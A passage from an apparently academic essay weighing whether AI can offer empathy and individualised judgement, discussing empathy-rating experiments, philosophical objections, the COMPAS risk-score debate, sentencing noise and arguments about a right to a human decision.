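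The researchers also offered people a choice between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the human. That figure is hard to take literally, because people who say they would wait two years may not actually do so. The other 60% preferred the immediate chatbot reply, and Harvard Business School AI Institute says that those who chose the AI mainly wanted speed or were curious. Some participants chose to wait just so that a person would read what they had written, even though they would get no reply, so better wording from an AI could not have given them what they wanted.

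The main result has held up in one small replication. In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, a class project, Stanford doctoral student Zhao (2025) repeated the basic version of the study with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4. Of 348 people recruited, 272 remained after exclusions, about enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The human label raised ratings of empathy by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original study. Again the gap was larger for shared feeling and concern than for understanding. Zhao did not find a significant effect of suspecting hidden AI help, though the sample was small for detecting one. The write-up gives two different sets of averages, but in both, people who believed they were reading a machine's words still rated them above 8 out of 10 for empathy on average.

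Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found less sign of a penalty for AI. They used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible break-up, half of them by people and half by GPT-4. Each participant rated five, having learned that the advice came from humans, that it came from AI, or nothing about its origin. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, GPT-4's advice scored 4.02 out of 5 for overall quality and the human advice 3.58. GPT-4 also scored higher for cognitive and motivational empathy. The effect of the label was not statistically significant on any measure. These are the average ratings, leaving out the group that had no label:

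| Rating out of 5 | Human text, human label | Human text, AI label | GPT-4 text, human label | GPT-4 text, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.58 | 3.54 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

The table seems to contradict Rubin's result less than the significance tests suggest. In all eight pairs, the AI label goes with the lower rating, though the gap is never more than 0.22 points. Festor and colleagues' second experiment, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page beside a small picture of a person or a robot. The AI label significantly lowered ratings of overall quality, from 3.91 to 3.60, and emotional empathy, from 3.41 to 3.08. GPT-4's advice still scored well above the human advice for quality, at 4.05 against 3.46, so the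 wording made about twice as much difference as the label.

Several features of Festor's design probably weakened the label's effect. Rubin's participants had just described something painful in their own lives and were reading a reply to it, while Festor's were judging advice to somebody else about a break-up. A person who isn't in distress has less reason to care whether anyone is sorry for her. Festor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that people in acute need might respond differently.

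The choice of texts may also matter. The advice came from an earlier experiment in which people and GPT-4 both wrote advice meant to sound human, and the researchers selected the 50 most human-looking pieces from each. This makes the comparison of wording fair, but it also removes mechanical phrasing that might remind a reader of the label. Some readers may not have believed that a machine had written the advice.

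Many participants also failed to take in the label. In the first experiment, 288 of 931 people, almost a third, misremembered what the researchers had told them about the author, and the researchers excluded them. Excluding people who missed the label is reasonable, but excluding so many after random assignment can leave groups that differ in other ways, which could shift the results in either direction. The failures also suggest that some of those who answered correctly had barely noticed the label or had guessed. The stronger effects in the second experiment, where a smaller share failed the check (103 of 616), support this explanation.

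I expect the label to matter most to someone who is upset, is reading about her own troubles, and knows who is replying. Much real comforting is like this. Perry and Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who takes a much warmer view of empathic AI, agree on the broad pattern. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review they wrote with two colleagues, concludes that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, rate any text lower when they think AI wrote it, and still tend to prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it.

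People can confide in a machine without believing that it cares, however. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had at some point found a chatbot empathic. Most thought that shared feeling and care were essential to human empathy and absent from AI. They still told it highly sensitive things, because they found it useful and felt that it understood their situation in depth. Weizenbaum's colleagues had similarly confided in ELIZA, though it gave them far less reason to.

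### The case for real empathy

These experiments show what people prefer, but not whether the preference is sound or a prejudice that will fade. Montemayor and colleagues argue that it is sound, at least in medicine. They describe clinical empathy as using one's own emotional responses to imagine what a particular moment is like for a patient, and they cite earlier research as evidence of three benefits.

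Empathy helps doctors take a better history. A doctor may need to know whether a patient became exhausted and then depressed, or the reverse. Patients often begin with an emotional hint, such as saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and say more only if the doctor seems to register it. Patients are also more likely to follow treatment when they trust the doctor, and they tend to trust a doctor who seems worried when they describe something worrying. Cancer patients who sensed that their doctor empathised with them during the diagnosis coped better afterwards and looked for treatment and support more actively.

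All of these benefits depend on how the doctor seems to the patient, so a machine that seemed the same might also produce them. That makes this part of the case a performance-based objection. Montemayor and colleagues also object on principle that AI can't empathise at all. In their account, empathy means following another person's emotional shifts with attention aimed at helping that person. An AI system applies general patterns to a patient's data and has no intention to help her, so they say any response that suits her does so only by accident.

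It seems wrong to call a chatbot's help accidental just because it doesn't feel the concern it expresses. A smoke alarm has no wish to save the family it wakes, but engineers designed and tested it to wake them. A well-tested chatbot could be reliable in the same way. The patient would still have no one trying to help her at that moment, and people disagree about whether she needs that as well as the help.

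Montemayor and colleagues deny that the person giving empathy has to be in any special conscious state. In their view, the patient has to *feel* that someone is empathising with her, and the clinician has to attend to her and be moved to help. In the terms used above, they put more weight on motivational empathy than on emotional empathy.

They add an ethical argument that would hold even if the machine worked well. If the patient thinks the machine cares about her, somebody has deceived her. If she knows it doesn't, they accept that it may be useful as a kind of "smart journal", but they object to calling it empathy. They fear that, because health systems are short of money, managers who can buy something called empathy will pay for fewer hours of nursing, until patients stop expecting a person to care. The worry is understandable given hospital budgets, but it is a prediction about institutions,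 and a hospital could prove it wrong by buying the software and keeping the nurses.

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (Perry, 2023), and at more length in the 2024 paper by Rubin and colleagues, Perry bases her argument on the fact that people have limited time and emotional energy. Empathy is tiring, people often avoid it, and they tend to save it for those close to them. "Empathy is hard work," she told a university audience in February 2026, according to The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026). When someone spends an evening listening to a friend whose father has died, the friend learns that he matters enough for her to give up the evening. A chatbot gives up nothing, and would respond as warmly to anybody else.

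In their reply *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, the Lund University philosophers Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) doubt that it matters whether empathy takes effort. They cite an experiment in which people who learned to think of empathy as unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of a group they were in conflict with. The person hugged would hardly think the hug less genuine after learning about that belief. They also imagine a personalised algorithm that treats one user as more important than anyone else, which would answer the complaint that AI is equally warm to everybody.

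Their first point is good and can be made more simply. Patients don't value nurses who find kindness easy any less than nurses who have to force themselves to be kind. Effort or sacrifice is evidence that someone cares, but it isn't the caring itself. The point about the personalised algorithm is less convincing. A company could sell a million copies, each devoted to its own customer, but none of them would have chosen that customer, whereas the friend who gave up her evening could have spent it with someone else.

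Perry, Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather later co-wrote a short letter, *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg et al., 2024), which compares empathic AI with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine. In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would believe it was all real. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only have the experience of it. A lonely man who thinks his chatbot loves him has the experience of being loved, but by the same reasoning he lacks something he wants, even if he never finds out.

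Nozick's experience machine is a better comparison for a machine that deceives its user than for one labelled as a machine. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour in the evening, knowing what it is, has not left the real world and can ring her sister afterwards. People's reactions to Nozick's case are also less firm than he supposed. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told people to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, roughly half said they would rather stay in it than return to an unknown real life. People may therefore be reluctant to plug in partly because they are reluctant to change. Still, many people who would happily use a comforting chatbot would be upset to learn that their closest friend had been one, and the experience machine helps to explain why.

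### Tired, partial and professional

*In praise of empathic AI*, a 2024 essay by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, leaves aside whether a machine can empathise and asks whether its expressions of empathy do people any good. Inzlicht and colleagues point out that human empathy often fails, because people avoid empathising with strangers, grow reluctant as they tire, and favour their own ethnic or religious group. When they put similar situations to ChatGPT, it didn't tire and treated different groups alike. These were informal trials of one chatbot, so they are weak evidence that AI in general is impartial, and a model that learns from human writing could learn human favouritism too. Their point that human empathy is scarce doesn't depend on those trials, since someone who turns to a chatbot at two in the morning often has nobody else to talk to.

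They also argue that people can be comforted by a machine without being fooled. Television viewers care about characters they know are invented, and some users of the companion app Replika grow deeply attached to it while knowing what it is. They insist that companies should tell people when empathy comes from a machine. They warn of several dangers, including that users will find ordinary friends disappointing by comparison, that companies will exploit users' trust, and that a chatbot will sympathise with someone who is behaving badly and ought to be told so.

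The psychologist Paul Bloom, who co-wrote the essay, has argued for years that empathy is a poor guide to moral decisions even in people. He thinks it works like a spotlight, falling only on those who are near, attractive or familiar. In an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, participants encouraged to empathise with a sick child were much more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Bloom prefers what he calls rational compassion, a concern for people's welfare that doesn't depend on sharing their feelings.

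Bloom's argument is awkward for Vos. A family court judge who shares the grief of the mother in front of her may give too little weight to a child who isn't in the room, and the federal judges who let off the sympathetic general arguably showed the fault Bloom describes. A judge needs cognitive empathy to grasp what a decision will mean to a family, but it is much less clear whether feeling the family's distress also helps. The argument has little force between friends, because partiality is part of what a friend offers. If a woman learned that her best friend would have sat up all night with any stranger, she might admire him, but she would see their friendship differently.

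*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. A hospice nurse at the end of a night shift may comfort a family without feeling much except tiredness, and nobody calls her a fraud. People who rule out AI because it can't feel are therefore applying a stronger standard than clinicians normally have to meet.

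The nurse shows that a person can comfort someone well without sharing the feeling at the time. But unlike a chatbot, she took up the work partly to help people, has probably lost someone herself, and would be troubled to learn that she had made a family's night worse. She still wants to help when she is too tired to share the family's feeling. If the family needs motivational empathy from her, she still has it, while today's chatbots, by most accounts, do not.

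How much that motive matters depends on what someone came for. In the 2024 paper, Rubin and colleagues suggest that patients come to therapy wanting practical tools, human connection, or a mix of both. A man learning a breathing exercise for his panic attacks loses little if the instructor is a program. Callers to crisis helplines mostly want someone to talk to, and a program may not meet that need as well. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) draws a similar distinction between an assistant that helps a patient and long-term treatment in which the patient has to feel truly cared for. Patients don't always know which they need. Someone who asks for coping techniques may use them only because a therapist she trusts keeps asking about them.

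### Acts that belong to someone in particular

For some acts, who performs them matters at least as much as what that person feels. In February 2023 a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University. Three days later an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College, in Tennessee, emailed its students about looking after one another. The office acknowledged at the end of the email that the text was paraphrased from ChatGPT. Students were angry, according to the student newspaper, the *Vanderbilt Hustler*, and an associate dean apologised the next day for poor judgement.

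It is not obvious what the office had done wrong, since the sentiments were unobjectionable and university condolences are formulaic even when people write them. Using somebody else's words was not the fault either. Staff routinely draft letters that a dean only signs, and nobody minds printed sympathy cards. But whoever buys a card has usually thought of the bereaved person, chosen the card and written a line by hand. The Vanderbilt message was about community, and its last line suggested that nobody in the community had stopped to think about what to say. Perry's argument fits this case well, because the students missed having a little of someone's time and attention.

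If the office had left out that last line, few students would have noticed anything, and the message might have comforted some of them, as messages labelled as human did in Rubin's experiments. This is uncomfortable for people who want institutions to be open about using AI, because the office fared worse by admitting it than it would have by keeping quiet. But a sender also has reason to be uneasy about a message that comforts people only while they are wrong about where it came from.

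A personal letter of condolence depends more on its author than a printed card does. When a friend writes to a widow that she remembers the husband singing in the car, she gives the widow a memory that nobody else could supply. A machine could help the friend with her spelling, or even the order of the paragraphs, without changing that memory. If the machine invented the memory, the letter would be worse than a printed card.

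Apology is the strictest case because the man who wronged his sister has to feel the regret himself. His mother could be sorrier than he is and still be unable to apologise for him, except in the weak sense of saying she is sorry it happened. The same is true of a machine, however much it feels. It can help him find words for regret he has, but it can also make it easier for him to send an apology he doesn't mean.

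Bad news has to be delivered, but unlike an apology it need not come from a particular person, so one doctor can deliver it in place of another. When a person tells a patient bad news, she can ask what happens next, and that person can notice if she has stopped listening and wait. *Why care resists coding*, an article on the moral limits of medical AI, emphasises this kind of answerability, and objects far less to AI that supports a clinician than to AI that replaces one in dealing with the patient. For the same reason, an employer who dismisses a woman after twenty years should probably tell her in person even if he feels nothing. Some philosophers would say he owes her this simply because she is a person, which Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect. Some people would rather read a scan result alone at home than watch a doctor's face. They lose little if software delivers the result,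 provided that a doctor rings soon afterwards.

### If a machine could feel

A machine's claim to feel sorrow does not show whether it does. A model trained on human writing would produce the same sentences either way, because it learned from people describing real sorrow. But if some future machine did share people's feelings, and there were good grounds for believing it, critics could no longer object that it fakes emotional empathy or deceives a patient who believes it feels for her.

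Montemayor and colleagues would still object to a machine that was conscious. They say in a footnote that their argument also covers conscious machines made from something other than living tissue, because such machines would lack the motivation that comes with attending to another person. But the footnote gives little reason to think that a conscious machine that shared a patient's fear could not also want to help her. Whether Perry's argument applied would depend on what the machine was like. A machine that felt for a million people at once, without giving anything up, would still not have chosen any of them, while one that could attend to only a few people, and found it tiring, would be much closer to a friend.

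A machine that felt what it expressed would lose some of the advantages that Inzlicht and colleagues praise. A chatbot can listen to distress all night without harm only because it doesn't suffer. If it did, a company that ran it around the clock for lonely customers would be overworking it as hospitals overwork their most overburdened nurses, and we would have to ask what we owed it. In a courtroom, Vos could no longer say that machines are incapable of mercy, but a machine that felt sympathy for the defendant might decide as unevenly as the human judges did.

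## Can a machine attend to the circumstances of one person?

An individualised decision responds to the facts of a person's case, including facts that no rule mentions, and not only to the group the person resembles. To make one, a judge has to notice facts such as whether a defendant stole baby milk or whisky, but she doesn't have to share his feelings. Many people doubt that a machine can make such a decision, whether or not it could ever feel anything.

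### Where general rules fail

Aristotle described this difficulty in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observed that all laws are general, but that on some matters no general statement is correct. A legislator therefore writes down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will fail in a few. When one of those cases arises, Aristotle thought it right to correct the law by deciding as the legislator would have if he had known about the case. He called this correction equity and compared it to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone.

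Aristotle thought these failures arose because human affairs are too varied for any general statement to fit them all, not because the law or the legislator was at fault. More careful drafting would therefore not remove the need for equity. A machine that reliably worked out what the legislator would have wanted would meet his description, so the chapter does not show that only a human could supply equity.

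He added that an equitable person takes less than his share even when the law is on his side. Nussbaum (1993) builds on this connection between attention to detail and leniency in *Equity and Mercy*. She argues that judges should follow an offender's life as a reader follows a character in a novel, and that those who do will tend to punish less harshly, because the details often reveal obstacles the offender did not choose. The judge still finds the offender guilty. Equity gives an unusual case the result that justice requires, while mercy imposes less punishment than justice permits. Details can also count against an offender, as when a burglar picks a widow's house on the day of her husband's funeral.

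American courts have had to decide how much of this attention the law must guarantee. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court overturned death sentences because juries had imposed them without standards. North Carolina responded by making death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Court rejected that law too, by five votes to four. Three of the majority wrote that it treated offenders as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass", although respect for humanity required a court to consider each one's character, record and crime. They also doubted that the law had removed discretion, because juries had long refused to convict guilty people they did not want executed and would go on doing so, without standards or review by a higher court.

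The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978) concerned a less rigid law. Ohio allowed a judge to spare a murderer for only three reasons: the victim had helped bring about the offence, the offender had acted under duress or strong provocation, or the offence was mainly the product of mental illness or deficiency. According to the main prosecution witness, Sandra Lockett, who was 21, waited in the getaway car while three men robbed a pawnshop. The pawnbroker was killed when he grabbed one robber's gun and it went off. That robber pleaded guilty, testified against Lockett and avoided the death penalty. A psychologist reported to Lockett's judge that she had good prospects of rehabilitation, but this was not one of the three reasons, and the judge said he had "no alternative" but to sentence her to death.

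The Supreme Court overturned the sentence. Four justices concluded that in nearly every capital case the judge or jury must be free to consider anything about the defendant's character, record or offence that she offers as a reason for a lesser sentence. They limited this requirement to capital cases, partly because an execution cannot be undone, and left states free to set mandatory sentences for other crimes. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the Court extended the principle to juveniles facing life without parole.

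Lockett's judge was human and had read about her life, but Ohio law limited him to checking for three mitigating factors. Having a human decide therefore does not guarantee an individualised decision, so the right to such a decision is different from the right to a human decision-maker.

### "People like me"

Critics of automated prediction make much the same complaint as the justices did in *Woodson*. They object that a machine that has learned from thousands of earlier defendants assesses people like the defendant rather than the defendant. Geddes argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms draw their authority from patterns in whole populations, and that this conflicts with the law's commitment to evaluating the individual carefully.

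Suppose a program gives 100 defendants the same 30% risk of reoffending, and 30 of them do reoffend. The score was right about the group, but a court could not have used it to work out which 30 would reoffend. Jailing all 100 would have locked up 70 people who were not going to commit a crime, and releasing them all would have freed the 30 who were.

More information helps, but it also shows that a person's score depends on the group he is placed in. Suppose 60 of the defendants have jobs and six of those 60 reoffend, while 24 of the 40 without jobs do. A program given this information scores the first group at 10% and the second at 60%. A man with a job has gone from 30% to 10% although nothing about him has changed, and both scores were accurate for the groups they described. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A programmer could go on dividing the groups by age, address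 or family, but smaller groups have fewer past cases to count, and a group containing only him has none.

COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, it draws on 137 questions, including some about education and employment, which defendants answer or staff complete from criminal records. Wisconsin's highest court has ruled that such a score may not be the deciding factor in a sentence.

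*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. Of the 3,317 people COMPAS rated as medium or high risk, 2,035 (61%) were arrested again within two years, as were 1,216 (31%) of the 3,897 people it rated as low risk. Its predictions of violent crime were correct only 20% of the time.

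The 61% figure is itself too high. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset kept too many reoffenders, because its compilers had applied a two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, but barely changes the program's error rates. The effect on the 61% follows from a short formula:

$$p = \frac{r(1-m)}{r(1-m) + (1-r)f}$$

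Here $p$ is the share of flagged people who reoffend, $r$ is the reoffending rate, $m$ is the share of reoffenders the program misses, and $f$ is the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. In the Broward data, $m$ was 37.4% and $f$ was 32.4%. This makes $p$ 61% with the original reoffending rate but about 52% with the corrected one, so a flagged person was only slightly more likely than not to be arrested again.

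The formula also helps to explain a dispute about race. ProPublica, the news organisation where Larson and colleagues worked, reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white ones. The program's maker, Northpointe, disputed the analysis. Larson and colleagues had also found that flags were about equally reliable for both groups (63% for black defendants and 59% for white ones). Both findings can be true because, when two groups have different rearrest rates, a program whose flags are equally reliable for both can't also have the same two error rates for both, unless its predictions are perfect. Black defendants who were never going to reoffend therefore had a more specific and stronger complaint than being judged by "people like me". They ran a greater risk of a false flag, partly because of how often police had arrested *other* black defendants.

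### Do human judges do anything else?

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that good human judgement also rests on generalisations. A judge who refuses bail to a man because he has missed two court dates is relying on what she believes about men who miss court dates. She bases that belief on the defendants she happens to remember, a sample nobody has checked. Huq also notes that engineers can give a machine evidence about the individual, while a human may have only statistics to go on. He sees no general reason to single out algorithms for failing to treat people as individuals.

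Huq does distinguish between predicting what someone will do and finding out what someone did. His example is a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. While he is out, he believes that the screen is blue because it usually is, and he would believe this whatever colour it was. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees the screen, so her belief depends on the actual colour. If both turn out to be wrong, he can put his mistake down to bad luck, but hers might indicate a problem with her eyesight.

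Courts have good reason to want her kind of evidence before they blame anyone. If 900 of the 1,000 people at a concert climbed the fence and the other 100 bought tickets, the statistics make each person, ticket holders included, 90% likely to have climbed it. If a court fined people on that basis, nobody would have a reason to buy a ticket next time. Huq accepts this point about deterrence but says the interest in deterrence belongs to the state, so it can't support an individual's objection. But the ticket holders have an interest of their own, because they obeyed the law and could be fined anyway. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people should have a fair opportunity to avoid punishment by obeying the law, and a fine based on statistics takes that away.

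Huq finds no obvious objection to basing predictions on evidence about whole populations, since governments already rely on such evidence when they require seat belts and vaccinations. These are poor comparisons, because a seat belt law requires the same small thing of every driver, whereas a bail decision based on a score jails one person and frees another. Using predictions in sentencing is even harder to justify, because a judge who adds a year for high risk is basing the punishment for a past crime partly on a prediction.

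The philosopher Christine Susienka makes a bolder claim in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". This can't be right. A patient choosing between an operation that kills one person in 100 and one that kills 30 in 100 would be foolish to ignore the difference, even though she will have only one operation. The man whose score fell from 30% to 10% also had a stronger argument for release afterwards. The weaker claim that probability doesn't settle his case is true.

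Susienka has a stronger case when she objects to a report about people who resemble her only "in certain limited respects", such as her postcode and her parents' actions. Nobody should spend longer in prison because of what their father did, even if that fact improves the prediction. But this objection is about which facts should count, and it applies equally to a human judge who holds a defendant's family against her. Susienka's main argument is that a person must take responsibility for a grave decision, and it doesn't depend on her view of probability.

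### A right to be an exception

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defends individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Human judges don't meet this definition either if it is read strictly. A judge who had never compared one burglary with another would have no idea whether a six-month sentence was harsh. In a more modest version, the judge would start from what is usual and stay open to finding that this case is different.

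Binns recognises that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that using human judgement unevenly can create inequities. Suppose a council lets a program decide clear-cut benefit claims and sends doubtful ones to an officer. A man with a borderline claim will meet the officer even if he has nothing to add, while a woman whose claim looks hopeless on the form will never get to give her excellent explanation.

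Consistency also depends on deciding which cases are alike. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that where society is already unjust, algorithms on their own compare cases too crudely. Two men may each have missed a court date, one because he fled and the other because his employer would have sacked him for going. A program that records only missed dates will treat both men the same, which is unjust to the second.

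*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) proposes a safeguard that doesn't require a human decider. Every rule learned from data fails for some people, and usually nobody can identify them beforehand, since anyone who could would correct the rule. People like them may be rare in the training data, their circumstances may have changed since the data was collected, or they may differ from others in a way the data doesn't show. Cen and Raghavan would therefore forbid a decision-maker to presume that a rule suits a particular person. Before making a decision that harms someone based on the rule, the decision-maker would have to be confident enough that she is not an exception, with more confidence required for graver harms.

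They name three things to consider: how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its prediction is, and how much harm the decision could do. Individual detail is not enough. They imagine a court deciding whether to confine a newborn for life because it is predicted to commit murder. The court could know everything there was to know about the baby and still not be justified in confining it, because so much of what will shape its life hasn't happened yet. More information can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from ignorance.

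The proposal would help people who can't prove that the rule was wrong about them. A defendant refused bail can never prove that he would have turned up for trial, because he was in jail that day, but he can still show that the court relied on a prediction too uncertain to justify jailing him.

The right to be an exception works less well when every option might harm somebody. Cen and Raghavan say that a decision-maker who is too uncertain should choose the less harmful course. A family court that is unsure about a violent father can't tell which course that is, because removing the child may do lasting damage and so may leaving her at home. Caution towards the father puts the child at risk. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh the two risks, because the right doesn't settle that.

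### When the machine reads the whole file

Much of this criticism was aimed at programs that convert a few fixed facts into a score. Cen and Raghavan wrote in 2022 that most, if not all, such programs can't take in a kind of information that was missing from their training data, whereas a judge who learns that a defendant looks after his grandmother can consider it at once. A language model can read a letter from the grandmother's doctor or the psychologist's report on Lockett, even if no programmer planned for either document. It may respond poorly, but it isn't limited to a fixed list of factors the way Ohio's judges were.

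This largely answers the complaint that a machine must ignore whatever doesn't fit its categories. It helps less when nobody wrote the circumstance down, because spending longer on the file won't reveal it. A well-designed model would ask questions, but a tenant who hides her difficulty with reading from a housing officer may hide it from a chatbot too.

A model can also identify a fact without letting it affect the decision. In Posner and Saran's war crimes case, GPT-4o identified the general's good works but gave them no weight, and the models that Katz and Zamir tested were also more rigid than people. A newer model or a better prompt might produce different results. For now, the evidence gives more reason to worry about how much weight a model gives an unusual circumstance than about whether it identifies one.

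Attending to more detail also makes a machine's judgement harder to check. Anyone can check a 30% risk score by finding 100 people who received it and counting how many reoffended. But a judgement based on one person's whole file has no such comparison group, because no other file is quite like it. Cen and Raghavan give a simple example of this trade-off. A program predicts a patient's health from similar earlier patients, and a data scientist adds her height and weight for every year of her life. The program then has more information about her but fewer similar patients to learn from. Human judges have the same difficulty with unique cases, and courts deal with it by giving reasons and allowing appeals instead of using statistics.

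A program's mistakes also have wider effects when many employers use it. Cen and Raghavan observe that an applicant whose CV puts off one employer may appeal to the next, but if every employer uses the same program, she faces the same mistake everywhere. This is true whether the program reads her whole CV or only counts her qualifications.

### Mercy or inconsistency?

Human judges differ more from one another than copies of one program do. Whether that is good depends on why they differ. Some differences are legitimate uses of discretion. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses "noise" for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. If one judge gives a burglar two years and another would have given him four, both may be within their discretion, but the difference is noise if the only reason for it is which judge was available.

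Federal judges have given very different sentences for the same case. In 1974 Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 federal judges in and around New York the same case files. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to 20 years with a fine of $65,000. In a study published in 1981, 208 federal judges sentenced the same 16 fictional offenders, and all of them chose prison in only three cases. Kahneman and his co-authors calculate that two of those judges picked at random would have differed by 3.8 years on average, when the average sentence was seven years. Both studies came before the federal sentencing guidelines of 1987, which Congress wanted partly because of such findings, so neither study is a good measure of American sentencing now.

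Real decisions can vary just as widely. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported in 2007 that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so differences between the applicants can't plausibly explain such a gap. At least one of the judges was applying a standard that had little to do with each applicant's circumstances.

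Mercy is a more plausible explanation when a judge is usually strict and occasionally lenient. Suppose she gives unusually light sentences to ten of 100 offenders. A researcher could change the names in all 100 files and give them back to her a year later. If her mood determined the first ten, she would pick only about one of them again. If she picks nine of them again, she is responding to something in the files. The researcher could then change one fact at a time to find out what it is. If a defendant loses his light sentence when the file no longer mentions his sick child, she was probably responding to the child, but if he loses it when his name is changed to a foreign-sounding one, she wasn't being merciful.

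The test is easier to run on a machine than on a judge, who may remember the files. But it can't rule out that a judge's steady response to a sick child reflects a personal sympathy her colleagues don't share. *Noise* counts steady differences of that kind as noise too, and attributes about as much of the variation in the 1981 study to them as to some judges being harsher overall. Paper files also leave out the defendant's manner in court, which may move a judge to mercy but may also mislead her.

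Some people would reject the test because they see mercy as a gift that nobody can claim as a right. On that view, a judge who spares one thief and not another just like him has done the second no wrong. This makes sense for someone forgiving a private debt, but a judge punishes on the public's behalf, and the second thief can reasonably ask what the first had that he lacked. Nussbaum's judge could tell him, because her leniency comes from something in the offender's story.

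But once a judge can state her reason, a programmer can write it down or a model can learn it from her decisions. Mercy that passes the test is therefore not a lasting reason to keep machines out. A programmer can't write down the reason that will matter in a case nobody has imagined yet. Aristotle meant equity for such cases, and it is still uncertain how well either judges or language models handle them.

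*Furman* and *Woodson* required American judges to treat like murderers alike and also to treat each as unique. Justice Antonin Scalia concluded in 1990 that no court could do both, and said he would stop enforcing the second requirement. Four years later Justice Harry Blackmun agreed that the two were irreconcilable, but concluded that the death penalty itself was unconstitutional.

### Thinking oneself the exception

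People who object to machine judgement are often thinking of their own case. In *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* (2023), Purcell and Bonnefon ran four experiments on how people would feel about an AI that observed their behaviour and scored their moral character. In the first, they asked a representative sample of 446 people in the United Kingdom about AI scoring of 17 psychological traits. For moral traits, 40% found the scoring unacceptable and 26% found it acceptable. People who expected the scores to be accurate were more willing to accept them.

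The next two experiments tested whether people know how ordinary they are. Purcell and Bonnefon used answers to an existing questionnaire to sort 131,015 people into 16 moral profiles, according to whether each person scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. About 500 new participants in each experiment answered the same questions and saw a summary of their own profile. They then guessed which bar was theirs on an unlabelled chart of how common each profile was. In the first of these experiments, 88% chose a bar that was too short. The second paid people for correct guesses and found much the same result.

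Guessing could explain part of this. Most people have common profiles by definition, so someone who picks a bar at random will usually pick one that is too short. Purcell and Bonnefon report that very few participants placed themselves among the most common profiles, which suggests more than chance was involved. The comparison also assumes that the people who answered the original questionnaire resemble the new participants.

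In the last experiment, 506 people mostly expected AI to do worse with unusual moral profiles than with typical ones. The more strongly they believed this, the worse they expected it to do with their own profile. An unplanned follow-up analysis by Purcell and Bonnefon suggested the link held only among people who thought AI had at least some trouble with unusual profiles.

These participants were probably right that a machine trained on many people will do worse with unusual ones, but they were wrong to think they were unusual themselves. Still, 16 profiles are a very coarse measure of a person. Two women with the same moral profile may have lived completely different lives, and a sentencing judge or a housing officer has to consider those lives. Some of the people who insist that a score misrepresents them will be right, and an official can't tell which ones without looking at their cases.

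## Is anyone owed a human decision when the machine's would be as good?

Suppose a machine could judge those cases as well as the best official, noticing the same unusual facts and giving them the right weight, so that its decisions were at least as accurate as a person's. That would remove every objection based on performance, including those about bias, rigidity and missing information. Anyone who still claimed a right to a human decision would have to base the claim on something other than the result.

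In 2020, before language models could write a passable judgment, Aziz Huq examined the possible grounds for a right to a human decision and concluded that none of them supports a general right. Anyone who defends a general right still has to answer his arguments.

### Huq's four grounds

Huq argues that a right to a human decision has content only if it requires a person's judgement after the machine has classified someone. Any system would satisfy a right to *some* human involvement, because people design every machine, choose its training data and decide where to use it. He considers machines only where they plausibly work, which he takes to be high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, such as benefit claims, hiring, and the predictions used in bail and sentencing.

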